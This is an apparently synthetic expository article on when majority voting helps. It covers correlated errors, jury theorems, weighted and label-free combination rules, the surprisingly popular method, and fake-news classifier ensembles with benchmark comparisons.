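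Latent correlation (*ρ*) and error correlation (*r*) are different quantities, and confusing them leads to large mistakes. In the example with *p* = 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.5 produces an error correlation of only about 0.29, because turning a continuous score into a right-or-wrong record discards information. The effective-number formula takes *r*, and the floor formula takes *ρ*. Putting *r* = 0.29 into the floor formula would predict a floor of 6% instead of 12%, and putting *ρ* = 0.5 into the effective-number formula would give a ceiling of 2 votes instead of 3.4. Aksu uses the same symbol for both quantities, so readers have to tell from context which one a formula requires.

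In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that the best possible rule for combining infinitely many votes has the same floor as the majority in this model, if true and false claims are equally common and voters are equally accurate on both. With interchangeable voters, the only information in the votes is how they split, and a split in favour of "false" is always more likely to come from a false claim than from a true one.

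That conclusion depends on the smooth spread of difficulty. In the 95/45 mix, a very large group that splits 55 to 45 in favour of "true" must be judging a hard, false claim, since an easy claim would split the group 95 to 5 and a hard, true one would split it 45 to 55. A combiner designed for this mix could side with the minority in close votes and be right every time. Real claims are unlikely to fall into two such distinct groups, but the example shows that a majority can be wrong even when the right answer can be worked out from the votes.

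A single shared factor may also be too simple to describe real errors. In one test reported in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models were wrong on the same 3.3% of questions, while a one-factor model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 0.1%. According to the paper, this gap is overstated because the fit used error correlation instead of latent correlation.

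### How far a majority can depart from its members' accuracy

Both the mixes and the Gaussian model assume something about how errors are distributed across claims. Counting votes gives the best and worst cases without such assumptions. For three classifiers that each have an accuracy of 0.6, these are the majority accuracies of 90% and 40% described earlier. The three classifiers cast 180 correct votes on 100 claims. A correct majority needs at least two correct votes, so the majority can be right on at most 90 claims. In the worst case, all three classifiers are right on every claim the majority gets right, and exactly one is right on every claim it gets wrong. If the majority is right on *M* claims, then 3*M* + (100 − *M*) = 180, so *M* is 40.

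Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, derived limits on majority-vote accuracy for any number of classifiers. They called the arrangements of votes that give the highest and lowest accuracy the pattern of success and the pattern of failure. Adding classifiers widens the range between the two. By the same counting, the majority of five classifiers, each with an accuracy of 0.6, can be right anywhere from 33% to 100% of the time.

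An earlier paper by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, lists all 28 ways in which three classifiers can each get six of ten items right. The majority beats the 64.8% expected from independent errors in 12 of them, matches a single classifier's 60% in 11 and falls below it in five. With 100 items there are 36,151 arrangements, and the majority does better than with independent errors in 41% of them and worse than a single classifier in 31%. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows which arrangements are likely in practice.

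The best arrangements require negative correlation, where one classifier tends to be right when another is wrong. In the 90% case above, *r* is −0.25 for every pair. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, consider negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems. Because the variance formula cannot give a negative value, the average correlation among *n* equally accurate voters also cannot be lower than −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.5 for three voters and −0.05 for 21.

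### Correlation weakens a majority but need not make it useless

It is easy to conclude from the floor that correlated voters have nothing to gain from a vote. Zhang's paper includes a formula that shows otherwise. It assumes three equally accurate voters whose accuracy varies from case to case according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right with probability

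$$M(r) = \frac{p\,\bigl(p+r(1-p)\bigr)\,\bigl(3-2p+r(2p-1)\bigr)}{1+r}$$

For *p* = 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time when *r* is 0, 76.2% when it is 0.1, 73.2% when it is 0.3 and 71.4% when it is 0.5. A correlation of 0.3 therefore removes more than half of the gain from voting. The majority is still more accurate than a single voter unless *r* = 1.

The opposite mistake is to treat a formula like this one as a general law that converts a correlation into an accuracy. Pairwise correlation alone does not determine how often a majority is right. Three of the 28 arrangements that Kuncheva and colleagues list are identical in every pairwise respect. Each classifier is right on six of the ten items, any two are both right on four, and *r* is 0.17 for every pair. Yet the majority's accuracy ranges from 40% to 80%:

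| All three right | Exactly two right | Exactly one right | None right | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 items | 6 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 items | 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 items | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

The reason is that a three-way vote also depends on how often all three voters are right together. Let *c* be the share of items on which a given pair is right, and *t* the share on which all three are. Adding up the three pairs counts an item once if exactly two voters are right and three times if all three are, so

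$$\text{majority accuracy} = 3c - 2t$$

Pairwise data fix *c* but leave *t* open. The three rows above have *c* = 0.4 and *t* = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Correlation can therefore rise without changing the majority's accuracy, provided *t* rises by three points for every two that *c* rises. Kaniovski (2009), in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, proves that for juries of every size there are cases in which all jurors are equally accurate, all pairs are equally correlated, and the majority's accuracy does not depend on the correlation.

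Reporting only a group's average accuracy and average error correlation isn't enough to determine how accurate its majority will be, even when the group is very large. The 80/30 mix has an error correlation of 0.19, and its majority accuracy approaches 80% as the group grows. If voters are instead right with probability 0.55 on 64% of claims and about 0.967 on the rest, the average accuracy is still 0.70 and the correlation still 0.19, but the limit is 100% because voters are more likely to be right than wrong on every claim. If the probabilities are 0.49 on about 48% of claims and 0.89 on the rest, the average accuracy and correlation are practically the same, but the limit is 52%.

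### Jury theorems for dependent votes

Mathematicians and economists have looked for conditions under which Condorcet's conclusions still hold when votes depend on each other. According to Zhang, this work goes back at least to Ladha. *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors* (Berg, 1993) addresses the same problem. One early result covers votes that depend on each other symmetrically, so that all voters are statistically alike, as are all pairs of voters. Under suitable conditions, a majority of such voters is still more likely to be right than any single voter. Those conditions must exclude cases like the 95/45 mix, where the voters are also interchangeable but the majority of a large group is right less often than a single voter.

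Peleg and Zamir (2008) show in *Condorcet Jury Theorem* when a majority becomes certain to be right as the number of voters grows, however their votes depend on one another. This happens if average accuracy stays above one half and the variance of the share of correct votes becomes negligible compared with the squared distance between average accuracy and one half. The share of correct votes is then centred above one half and varies too little to fall below it.

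Zero pairwise correlation therefore protects a very large vote, though not a vote of three. If the covariances add up to zero or less and average accuracy stays clearly above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the vote grows, even without full independence.

Peleg and Zamir also give conditions that any group must meet for its majority to approach certainty. One is that average accuracy must be at least one half plus the variance that remains in the vote share as the group grows. The 95/45 mix meets this condition, with an average accuracy of 0.70 against a required 0.56, but its majority still does not approach certainty, so the condition is not sufficient.

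A majority can be certain to be right even when votes are positively correlated. In one of Peleg and Zamir's constructions, slightly more than half of the voters are always right and the others all copy each other. The copying keeps the average covariance above zero however large the group becomes, but the copiers are always too few to win the vote.

Austen-Smith and Banks also questioned Condorcet's theorem in a 1996 paper, but their concern was strategic voting. As Peleg and Zamir explain, jurors may have reasons not to vote according to their own information. The paper is not evidence about correlated errors, which arise even when every voter reports an honest opinion.

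### When all voters see the same evidence

None of these results explains why errors coincide. Dietrich and List (2004) offer a causal explanation in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They model the jury as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Condorcet's independence assumption requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of the votes, so that each juror learns about the facts separately. In a courtroom, however, the facts produce a single body of evidence, and all the jurors form their opinions from it.

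The votes are then independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. As the jury grows, its majority converges on the verdict the evidence suggests. Dietrich and List prove that the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1.

Suppose that a search returns passages that point to the correct verdict for 90% of claims and to the wrong one for the other 10%. Each reader independently has an 80% chance of reaching the verdict that the passages point to. One reader is then right on 74% of claims (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), a majority of five on 85.4% and a majority of 21 on 89.9%. Adding more readers cannot raise accuracy above 90%, because voting corrects misreadings of the passages but not errors in the passages themselves. A single reader who never misread the passages would also be right on 90% of claims.

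This also limits how certain counting votes can make anyone. If true and false claims are equally common in this example, the verdict of even an infinitely large group has a 10% chance of being wrong. A platform that wants to be 95% sure before it labels a post could never reach that standard by adding readers. Dietrich and List prove that even an arbitrarily large jury may similarly be unable to establish guilt in a criminal trial if the standard of reasonable doubt is strict enough.

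In 2013, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann extended this account from shared evidence to other common causes of votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses shared perspectives. Two people who read different articles may still make the same mistake because they hold the same background belief, and two classifiers may do so because they learned from the same labels. The five votes that Pavlíček and colleagues combined had almost all their causes in common, because a single model produced them by reading the same passages in five different orders.

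The causal account suggests looking for new evidence before adding voters. Suppose two large groups of readers work from separate searches. Each search points to the correct verdict for 90% of claims, and their errors are independent. The groups then agree on the correct verdict for 81% of claims and on the wrong one for 1%. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time, compared with 90% for a single group, however large. This gain disappears if both searches return copies of the same news report.

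## Rules that do more than count heads

Even without new evidence, a system may be able to extract more information from the votes it already has. A simple majority does not account for how accurate each voter is, which voters tend to err together, how common false claims are or why people voted as they did. Other rules use some of this information, which must come from labelled claims, patterns of agreement, voters' answers to an extra question or their written reasons.

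### Weighting votes by accuracy

For the three independent voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whose majority was right only 79.2% of the time, no rule can do better than following the best one. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman give the optimal rule for independent voters of unequal accuracy. Voter *i*, with accuracy $p_i$, gets the weight

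$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the verdict with the larger total weight wins.

The logarithm comes from Bayes' theorem. If true and false claims are equally common and a voter is equally accurate on both, a vote of "false" multiplies the odds that the claim is false by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. When votes are independent, these factors multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

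In the example, the best voter has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each, so they can never outvote the best one. Weaker voters can still be useful in other groups, such as Shapley and Grofman's example of five voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. There, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, one of the best voters alone is right 90% of the time, and the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the two strong voters decide the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the three weak ones decides it when they don't.

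*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to *K* possible answers. If wrong votes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the weight becomes $\ln\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$. With AVeriTeC's four verdicts, a voter who is right only 40% of the time would still have a positive weight, because guessing would be right 25% of the time. When all voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule reduces to counting votes, so weighting doesn't help with repeated readings by one model.

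Voters' accuracies normally have to be estimated from labelled claims, and small samples give poor estimates. A voter whose true accuracy is 0.8 will quite often score anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88 on 100 claims, which would give it a weight between 0.94 and 1.99. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of combined human and machine decisions, notes that a simple majority is surprisingly hard to beat consistently, because it has no parameters to estimate and so cannot overfit. Exact weights often don't matter, though, because many different sets of weights pick the same winner for every possible combination of votes.

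Shared errors are a more serious problem, because the formula counts the same opinion once for each voter who repeats it. Suppose one voter is right 80% of the time and two others, who always vote alike, are right 70% of the time. Their separate weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85, so the pair always outvotes the first voter and the result is right 70% of the time. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating such a bloc as a single voter. The pair then has a weight of 0.85, so the better voter decides and accuracy rises to 80%. Shapley and Grofman expect this to work well even if the blocs are slightly correlated with each other, but the method requires knowing who belongs to which bloc.

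### Choosing how many flags are enough

False claims are usually rarer than true ones on a live platform, and a voter's two error rates usually differ. The same Bayesian calculation handles both. The score starts at the logarithm of the prior odds that a claim is false. A flag adds the logarithm of the voter's true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, and silence adds the logarithm of the false-negative rate divided by the true-negative rate. Shapley and Grofman point out that unequal prior odds do not change the weights but do require a special majority. Dietrich shows that a similar rule holds when voters report degrees of belief instead of votes.

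In this example, a platform uses three detectors that each flag 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones, and 2% of all claims are false. Out of 10,000 claims, one detector flags 160 of the 200 false ones and 490 of the 9,800 true ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are correct. The table shows the results when the platform requires one, two or three flags, first with independent errors and then with an error correlation of 0.3 within each class. The correlated figures use the Beta model that gave the three-voter formula in the previous section.

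| Flags required | Share of false claims caught, independent | Precision, independent | Share caught, *r* = 0.3 | Precision, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 25% | 80% | 25% |
| Any of the three | 99% | 12% | 95% | 15% |
| Two of the three | 90% | 72% | 84% | 33% |
| All three | 51% | 99% | 61% | 60% |

The independent columns show why a high threshold is attractive when wrongly flagging a post would do serious harm, but they don't separate split votes from unanimous ones. When exactly two of the three detectors flag a claim, it is false only 52% of the time, and most of the majority's precision comes from the unanimous cases. A platform that shows users "flagged by majority" leaves out whether the vote was unanimous.

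Correlation does the most harm on true claims. Three independent detectors would all flag one true claim in 8,000. With a correlation of 0.3, they all flag about one in 122, and because true claims are 49 times as common as false ones, these shared false alarms outweigh the gain from combining the detectors. Raising the threshold further may not help. If every detector wrongly flags the same 1% of true claims, perhaps satire or badly worded news, those 98 claims will be flagged at any threshold. Even if all 200 false claims are caught, precision then cannot exceed 200 / 298, or 67%, however many detectors vote.

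### Estimating accuracy without labels

It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without knowing any right answers, but agreement between voters contains some of the information. On a two-label question, suppose two voters with accuracies *p* and *q* err independently and are equally accurate on true and false claims. They agree at a rate *a* that satisfies

$$2a-1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

If three voters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and make independent errors, the first agrees with each of the others on 58% of claims, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. The first voter's accuracy, $p_1$, can be recovered from these three rates, which give $(2p_1-1)^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$. If the voters are better than guessing, $p_1$ is 0.9.

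Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method of this kind in 1979. It alternates between estimating the verdicts and estimating the voters' error rates. The full version has separate error rates for each label, but a simpler one with a single accuracy per voter is enough to show the steps. Five voters judge seven claims:

| Claims | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
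| 1 and 2 | false | false | true | false | false | false |
| 3 and 4 | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| 5 and 6 | false | false | false | false | true | false |
| 7 | false | false | true | true | true | true |

1. Take the majority verdicts as a first guess at the truth. A and B match them on six of seven claims (86%), and C, D and E on five (71%).
2. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability of each verdict, assuming independent votes. On claim 7, A and B now outweigh the other three, and the probability that the claim is false is 70%.
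3. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each verdict in proportion to its probability. A and B rise to 95%, while C, D and E fall to 61%.
4. Repeat until the numbers settle. After the next round the probability that claim 7 is false is 99%, and the estimates approach 100% for A and B and 57% for the others.

The method overturned a three-to-two majority because the two dissenters looked more reliable elsewhere. That is reasonable if the five voters err independently. But if A and B are copies of one model, their perfect agreement is not evidence that they are accurate, and the table would look the same in either case.

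A correlated bloc can make the method worse than a simple majority. Suppose two voters always vote alike and are right 60% of the time, while three independent voters are each right 70% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right on 72% of claims. The pair matches that majority on 85% of claims, because it supplies two of the five votes, while each independent voter matches it on only 69%. The next round therefore gives the pair enough weight to outvote the other three. With many claims, the accuracy estimates converge on 100% for the pair and 54% for each of the others, and the final verdicts are right 60% of the time. The three independent voters alone would have been right 78% of the time.

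Tests on language models have also given mixed results. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used between 11 and 20 small models to judge answers and comments. The Dawid-Skene method beat a simple majority on three of six datasets with discrete labels and lost on the other three. It was right 73.5% of the time on toxic comments, against 69.1% for the majority, but only 55.1% of the time on one set of preferences between answers, against 70.1%. Correlated errors among the judges would produce losses of this kind, but the comparison does not isolate the cause.

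Ai and colleagues got better results with four models from different developers. They estimated each model's accuracy from patterns of agreement, then applied log-odds weights to the votes. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the weighted vote scored 90.4%, against 89.3% for a simple majority and 91.0% for the best model. On preferences between answers, it scored 73.7%, against 72.2% for the majority and 73.1% for the best model. The weighted vote therefore beat the majority by 1.1 and 1.5 points, but it beat the best model only on preferences.

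### Modelling what the voters have in common

The Dawid-Skene method models agreement between judges as having one hidden cause, the truth. CARE also includes other causes, such as a shared liking for long or formal answers. It works out which judges' scores vary together, then separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that influence many judges. One factor represents quality and the rest represent shared biases. The final score weights judges by how closely their scores follow the quality factor.

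The scores alone don't determine which factor is quality. By default, CARE picks the one that explains the most shared variation, which assumes that judges respond to quality more strongly than to anything else they have in common. This assumption may not hold for misinformation. If plausibility affects the judges' scores more than truth does, the method will estimate plausibility. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of items that humans have rated, which reintroduces the need for labels.

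On one scoring dataset, CARE reduced the average error by 26.8% compared with a majority vote, and one of its two versions had the highest accuracy on five of the six discrete datasets. But the versions sometimes performed very differently. On one preference dataset they scored 54.3% and 69.5%, compared with 62.6% for a simple majority vote. A user without labels might not know which version to choose.

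Another experiment tested shared errors more directly by giving the judges worthless answers known to fool language models, such as a single semicolon or the words "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of them, depending on the type. CARE rejected all answers of two of the six types but accepted 37% to 50% of each of the other four. Community Notes on X also tries to discount a shared bias by rewarding notes that appeal to raters who usually disagree with each other.

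### Learning the combination from labels

With enough labelled claims, a trained combiner can learn which verdict tends to be correct for each combination of the members' verdicts, without assuming anything about how errors arise. These should not be claims the members were trained on, or the combiner will learn to rely most on whichever member memorised them best.

The simplest combiner is a lookup table with one row for each pattern of votes. In the earlier example of one voter with an accuracy of 0.8 and two identical voters with 0.7, the table would show that a claim is false only 37% of the time when the pair votes "false" and the other voter votes "true". The combined verdict would therefore match the single voter's, and nobody would have to specify that the other two are copies. A logistic regression on the votes can also learn this, by giving the pair a smaller combined weight than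 the single voter.

A lookup table can learn rules that no weighted vote can express. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters judging a series of claims. On each claim, one voter, not always the same one, is certain to be wrong, while the other two are each right 90% of the time. All three can agree only when they are all wrong. Following the majority is right on 81% of claims, but following the majority when the vote is split and reversing it when the vote is unanimous is right on 82%. This case is artificial, but it shows that greater agreement among voters isn't always stronger evidence that they are right.

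A lookup table needs many labelled examples because the number of vote patterns doubles with every added member, from 32 with five members to 8,192 with thirteen. Turkmen and colleagues used about 8,000 labelled examples to fill a table of this kind for true-or-false versions of MMLU questions. The error was 14.1% with six well-chosen models but about 17.1% with all thirteen, largely because many patterns were too rare to estimate. A logistic regression needs far fewer examples, since it has only one weight per member, but it misses more complicated relationships between votes. Either kind of combiner can also go wrong when the claims or the models change. One that learned from claims picked by fact-checkers may have the wrong prior odds for ordinary posts, and a model update can change which members make the same mistakes.

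Labels can also help decide which members to include. Turkmen and colleagues prove that the best committee of a given size consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a weaker model may add more than a stronger one that repeats what the committee already has. Their method therefore starts with the most informative model, then keeps adding the model whose votes most reduce the uncertainty left about the label after counting the committee's existing votes. This reduction is called *mutual information*, written *I*.

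When errors are unrelated to the label, the gain from adding model *j* to a committee *S* has three parts:

$$\Delta(j \mid S) = I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S)$$

*Y* is the true label, *X* stands for votes and *E* for errors. The first term rewards a model whose vote is informative by itself, and the second penalises votes that the committee could already predict. The third, surprisingly, rewards correlated errors. If one model's mistakes help predict another's, a good combiner can use the pattern to correct them. Simple vote counting can't do this, so a committee chosen this way is better suited to a trained combiner than to a majority vote.

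On medical questions, this selection gave an error of 16.3% with five models, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. In a representative run, it picked two OpenAI models and three from other developers, while ranking by accuracy put four OpenAI models first. The best single model in that run had an error of 16.9%, so a five-model committee improved on it by about half a percentage point when chosen this way, but not when chosen by accuracy. A rule that used only the first two terms gave too much weight to diversity and included models with accuracies around 66%.

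### The surprisingly popular answer

All the methods so far need many claims, with or without labels. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule that works on a single question. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this tend to expect that others won't. People who answer yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average predicted share for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual share falls short of it, so "no" wins although only a minority chose it.

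An example with two possible worlds shows why this should work. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes, and if it were not, 60% would. Most people say yes in both worlds, so a majority vote cannot tell them apart. If people know these two percentages but are unsure which world they live in, they will predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is 60%, lower than predicted, which points to the world where the answer is no.

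Asking people how confident they are is not enough to identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of people say yes with a confidence of 2/3 and one third say no with a confidence of 5/6. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so no rule based only on votes and confidence could get both right. People's predictions of how others will vote differ between the two questions, and this difference reveals the correct answers.

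The rule addresses one kind of shared error, in which many people rely on the same widely known but misleading fact. A majority vote counts that fact once for every person who knows it, while people's predictions of how others will vote let the rule discount it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024), which extends the method to partial rankings, notes that a large enough crowd is certain to find the correct answer even if the experts are a minority. That guarantee holds only if people can judge how others would vote in each possible world and some of them have evidence that points to the correct answer. If the available evidence is misleading, the rule returns the answer that best fits that evidence.

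Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes and the rule had little opportunity to overturn the majority. The art professionals resembled the cautious detectors in Zhu's analysis. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of them did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

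Later tests on future events found much smaller gains. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared it with a majority vote in three preregistered studies:

| Events and voters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| The same games, top fifth on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
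| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| The same races, best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The differences are only a few events each and could be chance, but they suggest that the rule needs voters who know something about the subject. Calling oneself an expert was not enough, since among self-described experts on the elections the rule scored 71.8% and the majority 77.3%. An earlier test on football games by Lee and colleagues also favoured the majority, but predicting a game is a harder test than naming a capital because there may be no informed minority to find. Prelec and colleagues warn that on controversial topics, which can include news claims, people who want an answer to win can deliberately predict that few others will choose it.

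For language models, Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the rule gives the right answer a smaller expected lead than a majority vote does. In a simulation of four independent voters with accuracies from 0.6 to 0.9, the rule was right 79.9% of the time and the majority vote 85.1%. This is not quite a test of the original idea, because the voters did not predict each other's answers. The predictions came from how often their answers had coincided across all questions, so they could not reflect anything unusual about a particular question. The result does not settle what would happen if models had to make the predictions themselves for a Philadelphia question.

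### Checking the reasons instead of the answers

Other methods decide between conflicting answers by using the reasoning that language models usually write out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, split each model's reasoning into short steps and merge steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree that branches wherever the models' reasoning diverges. At each branch, another model, the auditor, reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each side, then chooses the better-supported side. The researchers train the auditor on examples with known answers so that it learns not to follow the larger group automatically.

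Replacing a majority vote with this audit raised accuracy by about 3.2 points on average across four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. On school mathematics problems, the audit recovered the right answer in 65% of cases where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, and kept the right answer in 97% of cases where the majority was right. At these rates, it improves on majority voting if there is at least one recoverable mistake for every 24 correct majorities. Stronger models leave fewer such mistakes, and with the strongest of the small models tested, the gain on these problems fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. The audit can do little if every model follows the same wrong reasoning, because the tree then has no branch at which to catch the error.

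In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) collected 16 answers from each of three reasoning models to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. When a model's most frequent answer was wrong, the correct one appeared among its 16 answers only 43% of the time. By contrast, any split vote on a true-or-false claim includes the correct verdict, though a lone correct vote may be a lucky guess.

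Ma and Zhang also tested three ways of producing a new answer, counting separately the wrong answers each one corrected and the right answers it spoiled. They replaced the original vote only if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. Reasoning by a stronger model often helped, but combining the two models showed no clear advantage over using the stronger one alone. Running programs written by the original model worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and spoiled none. Running a program gives a model a result that it did not have when it voted. In fact-checking, a new search might do the same if it finds evidence other than the passages that misled the voters.

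## Benchmark tests of fake-news classifier ensembles

Most published fake-news ensembles combine classifiers trained on the same labelled texts, without searching for evidence. The shared texts give the classifiers a common cause of error, which builders try to counter by varying what each one learns from or how it learns.

### How builders make members differ

*Bagging*, short for bootstrap aggregating, varies the training examples. The builder draws *n* texts at random, with replacement, from a training set of *n* texts, so some appear several times and about 37% never appear. The builder trains the same algorithm on many such samples, and the resulting classifiers vote. A random forest does this with decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about a text, and also limits each question to a random subset of the features.

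Bagging averages out errors that depend on which texts happened to be in a sample, but it cannot remove errors learned from a pattern found in most of the training set, because every large sample drawn from that set will also contain the pattern.

*Boosting* trains classifiers one after another, giving more weight to texts that earlier classifiers got wrong. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire created in 1995, starts with equal weight on every text. If the first classifier gets two texts out of ten wrong, AdaBoost adjusts the weights so that those two carry half of the total, and each counts four times as much as a text the classifier got right. In the final vote, a classifier with a weighted error rate of $\varepsilon$ gets the weight $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is half the log-odds weight for independent voters. A text with a wrong label is repeatedly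 counted as a mistake, so its weight keeps growing.

Another approach trains different algorithms on the same features. The resulting classifiers separate true from false texts differently, so they may disagree about borderline ones. But if a misleading word is strongly associated with one label in the training data, all of them will probably learn that association.

*Multi-view ensembles* give the members different information about the same item, such as its wording, its publisher, its pictures or the way it spreads through a network. Of all these methods, this comes closest to giving voters separate evidence. But the extra information is often unavailable. *DRES* (Farhangian, Ensina and colleagues, 2025) uses only text because details about speakers and users are often missing or inconsistent across datasets.

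Classifying text and images separately can also miss evidence that only their combination contains. If a genuine photograph of one event appears with an accurate report of another, neither an image-only nor a text-only classifier can detect the mismatch. In *Utilizing Ensemble Learning for Detecting Multi-Modal Fake News*, Luqman, Faheem and colleagues (2024) therefore combine text and image features before passing them to any classifier.

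### Scores of the vote and of its best member

Scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but two older trials show clearly what voting did and did not add. Patil (2022), in *Fake News Detection Using Majority Voting Technique*, trained nine algorithms on word frequencies from a set of 20,800 news articles on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, and used a fifth of the articles (4,160) for testing. The majority vote was right on 96.38% of the test articles, the average member on 92.4% and the best member, a support vector machine, on 96.49%. The paper concludes that voting was more accurate than the individual classifiers, but the vote got about five fewer articles right than the support vector machine, a difference well within chance.

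If nine classifiers with those accuracies had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been wrong on at most about one article in the test set. The actual vote was wrong on about 150, so nearly all of its errors must have come from the classifiers' tendency to be wrong on the same articles.

Some of the classifiers in Patil's ensemble were themselves ensembles. A single decision tree was right 88.5% of the time, a random forest 91.6%, AdaBoost 92.7% and XGBoost, a later boosting method, 95.8%. Combining trees improved accuracy, but the support vector machine, a single model, beat all three ensembles. Voting did better in *Optimization and Improvement of Fake News Detection using Voting Technique* (Chinta, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023), which reported that a vote of five similar classifiers outperformed the individual ones on three datasets.

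Luqman and colleagues tested bagging on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, using about 683,000 posts with both text and a picture. Bagged neural networks were right 88.83% of the time, compared with 86.73% for a single network of the same type. With so many posts, the 2.1-point gap is far too large to be sampling noise. However, the researchers picked this ensemble as the best of four, and they report that an earlier detector, FakeNED, was slightly more accurate, at 89.25%. They also report a correlation of 0.49 between predictions and labels, but the ensemble's accuracy, precision and recall together imply about 0.74, so the size of the gain should be treated with some caution.

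More recent ensembles usually combine pretrained language models, but their margins over the best single model can be just as thin. *Identifying Disinformation on the Extended Impacts of COVID-19* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combined RoBERTa, DeBERTa and XLNet, each trained further on texts about long COVID and reinfection. Of 293 test items, XLNet alone classified 272 correctly (92.83%) and a soft vote of the three models 273 (93.17%). A new rule that ranks the models by their confidence on each item got 274 right (93.52%). The paper describes this rule as having "significantly enhanced" accuracy, but with 293 items each score is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

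Farhangian and colleagues built a much larger pool of 140 classifiers. They converted each text into numbers in 14 ways, from simple word vectors to the internal representations of the language models Llama 3 and Mistral, and trained ten algorithms on each version. They then trained a combiner to merge all the classifiers or a smaller group. The table gives macro-F1 for political claims with six labels (LIAR), and for COVID tweets and news articles with two labels each.

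| Ensemble | LIAR | COVID tweets | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten algorithms, best single representation | 0.260 | 0.943 | 0.951 |
| Best single algorithm, all 14 representations | 0.250 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| All 140 classifiers | 0.243 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| DRES, a different selection for each item | 0.371 | 0.973 | 0.986 |

Using all 140 classifiers was no better than using 10 or 14 of them, though those two smaller groups were chosen in hindsight as the best of their kind. Choosing classifiers separately for each text did help. DRES does this in two steps. It first finds the most similar training texts under each of the 14 representations. It treats a representation as easy for the new text if those similar texts lie among others with the same label, and it picks the easiest one. It then lets only the classifiers that did well on similar texts vote.

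The gains over the other ensembles are statistically significant on all three datasets. A second table in the paper gives lower scores for the same version of DRES, 0.961 on COVID tweets and 0.982 on news articles, which would reduce the gains over the full pool to 2.0 and 3.2 points. These comparisons show that selecting classifiers works better than pooling them all. They are weaker evidence that an ensemble is necessary, since a single BERT classifier from an earlier paper scored 0.944 on the COVID tweets, about the same as all 140 classifiers together.

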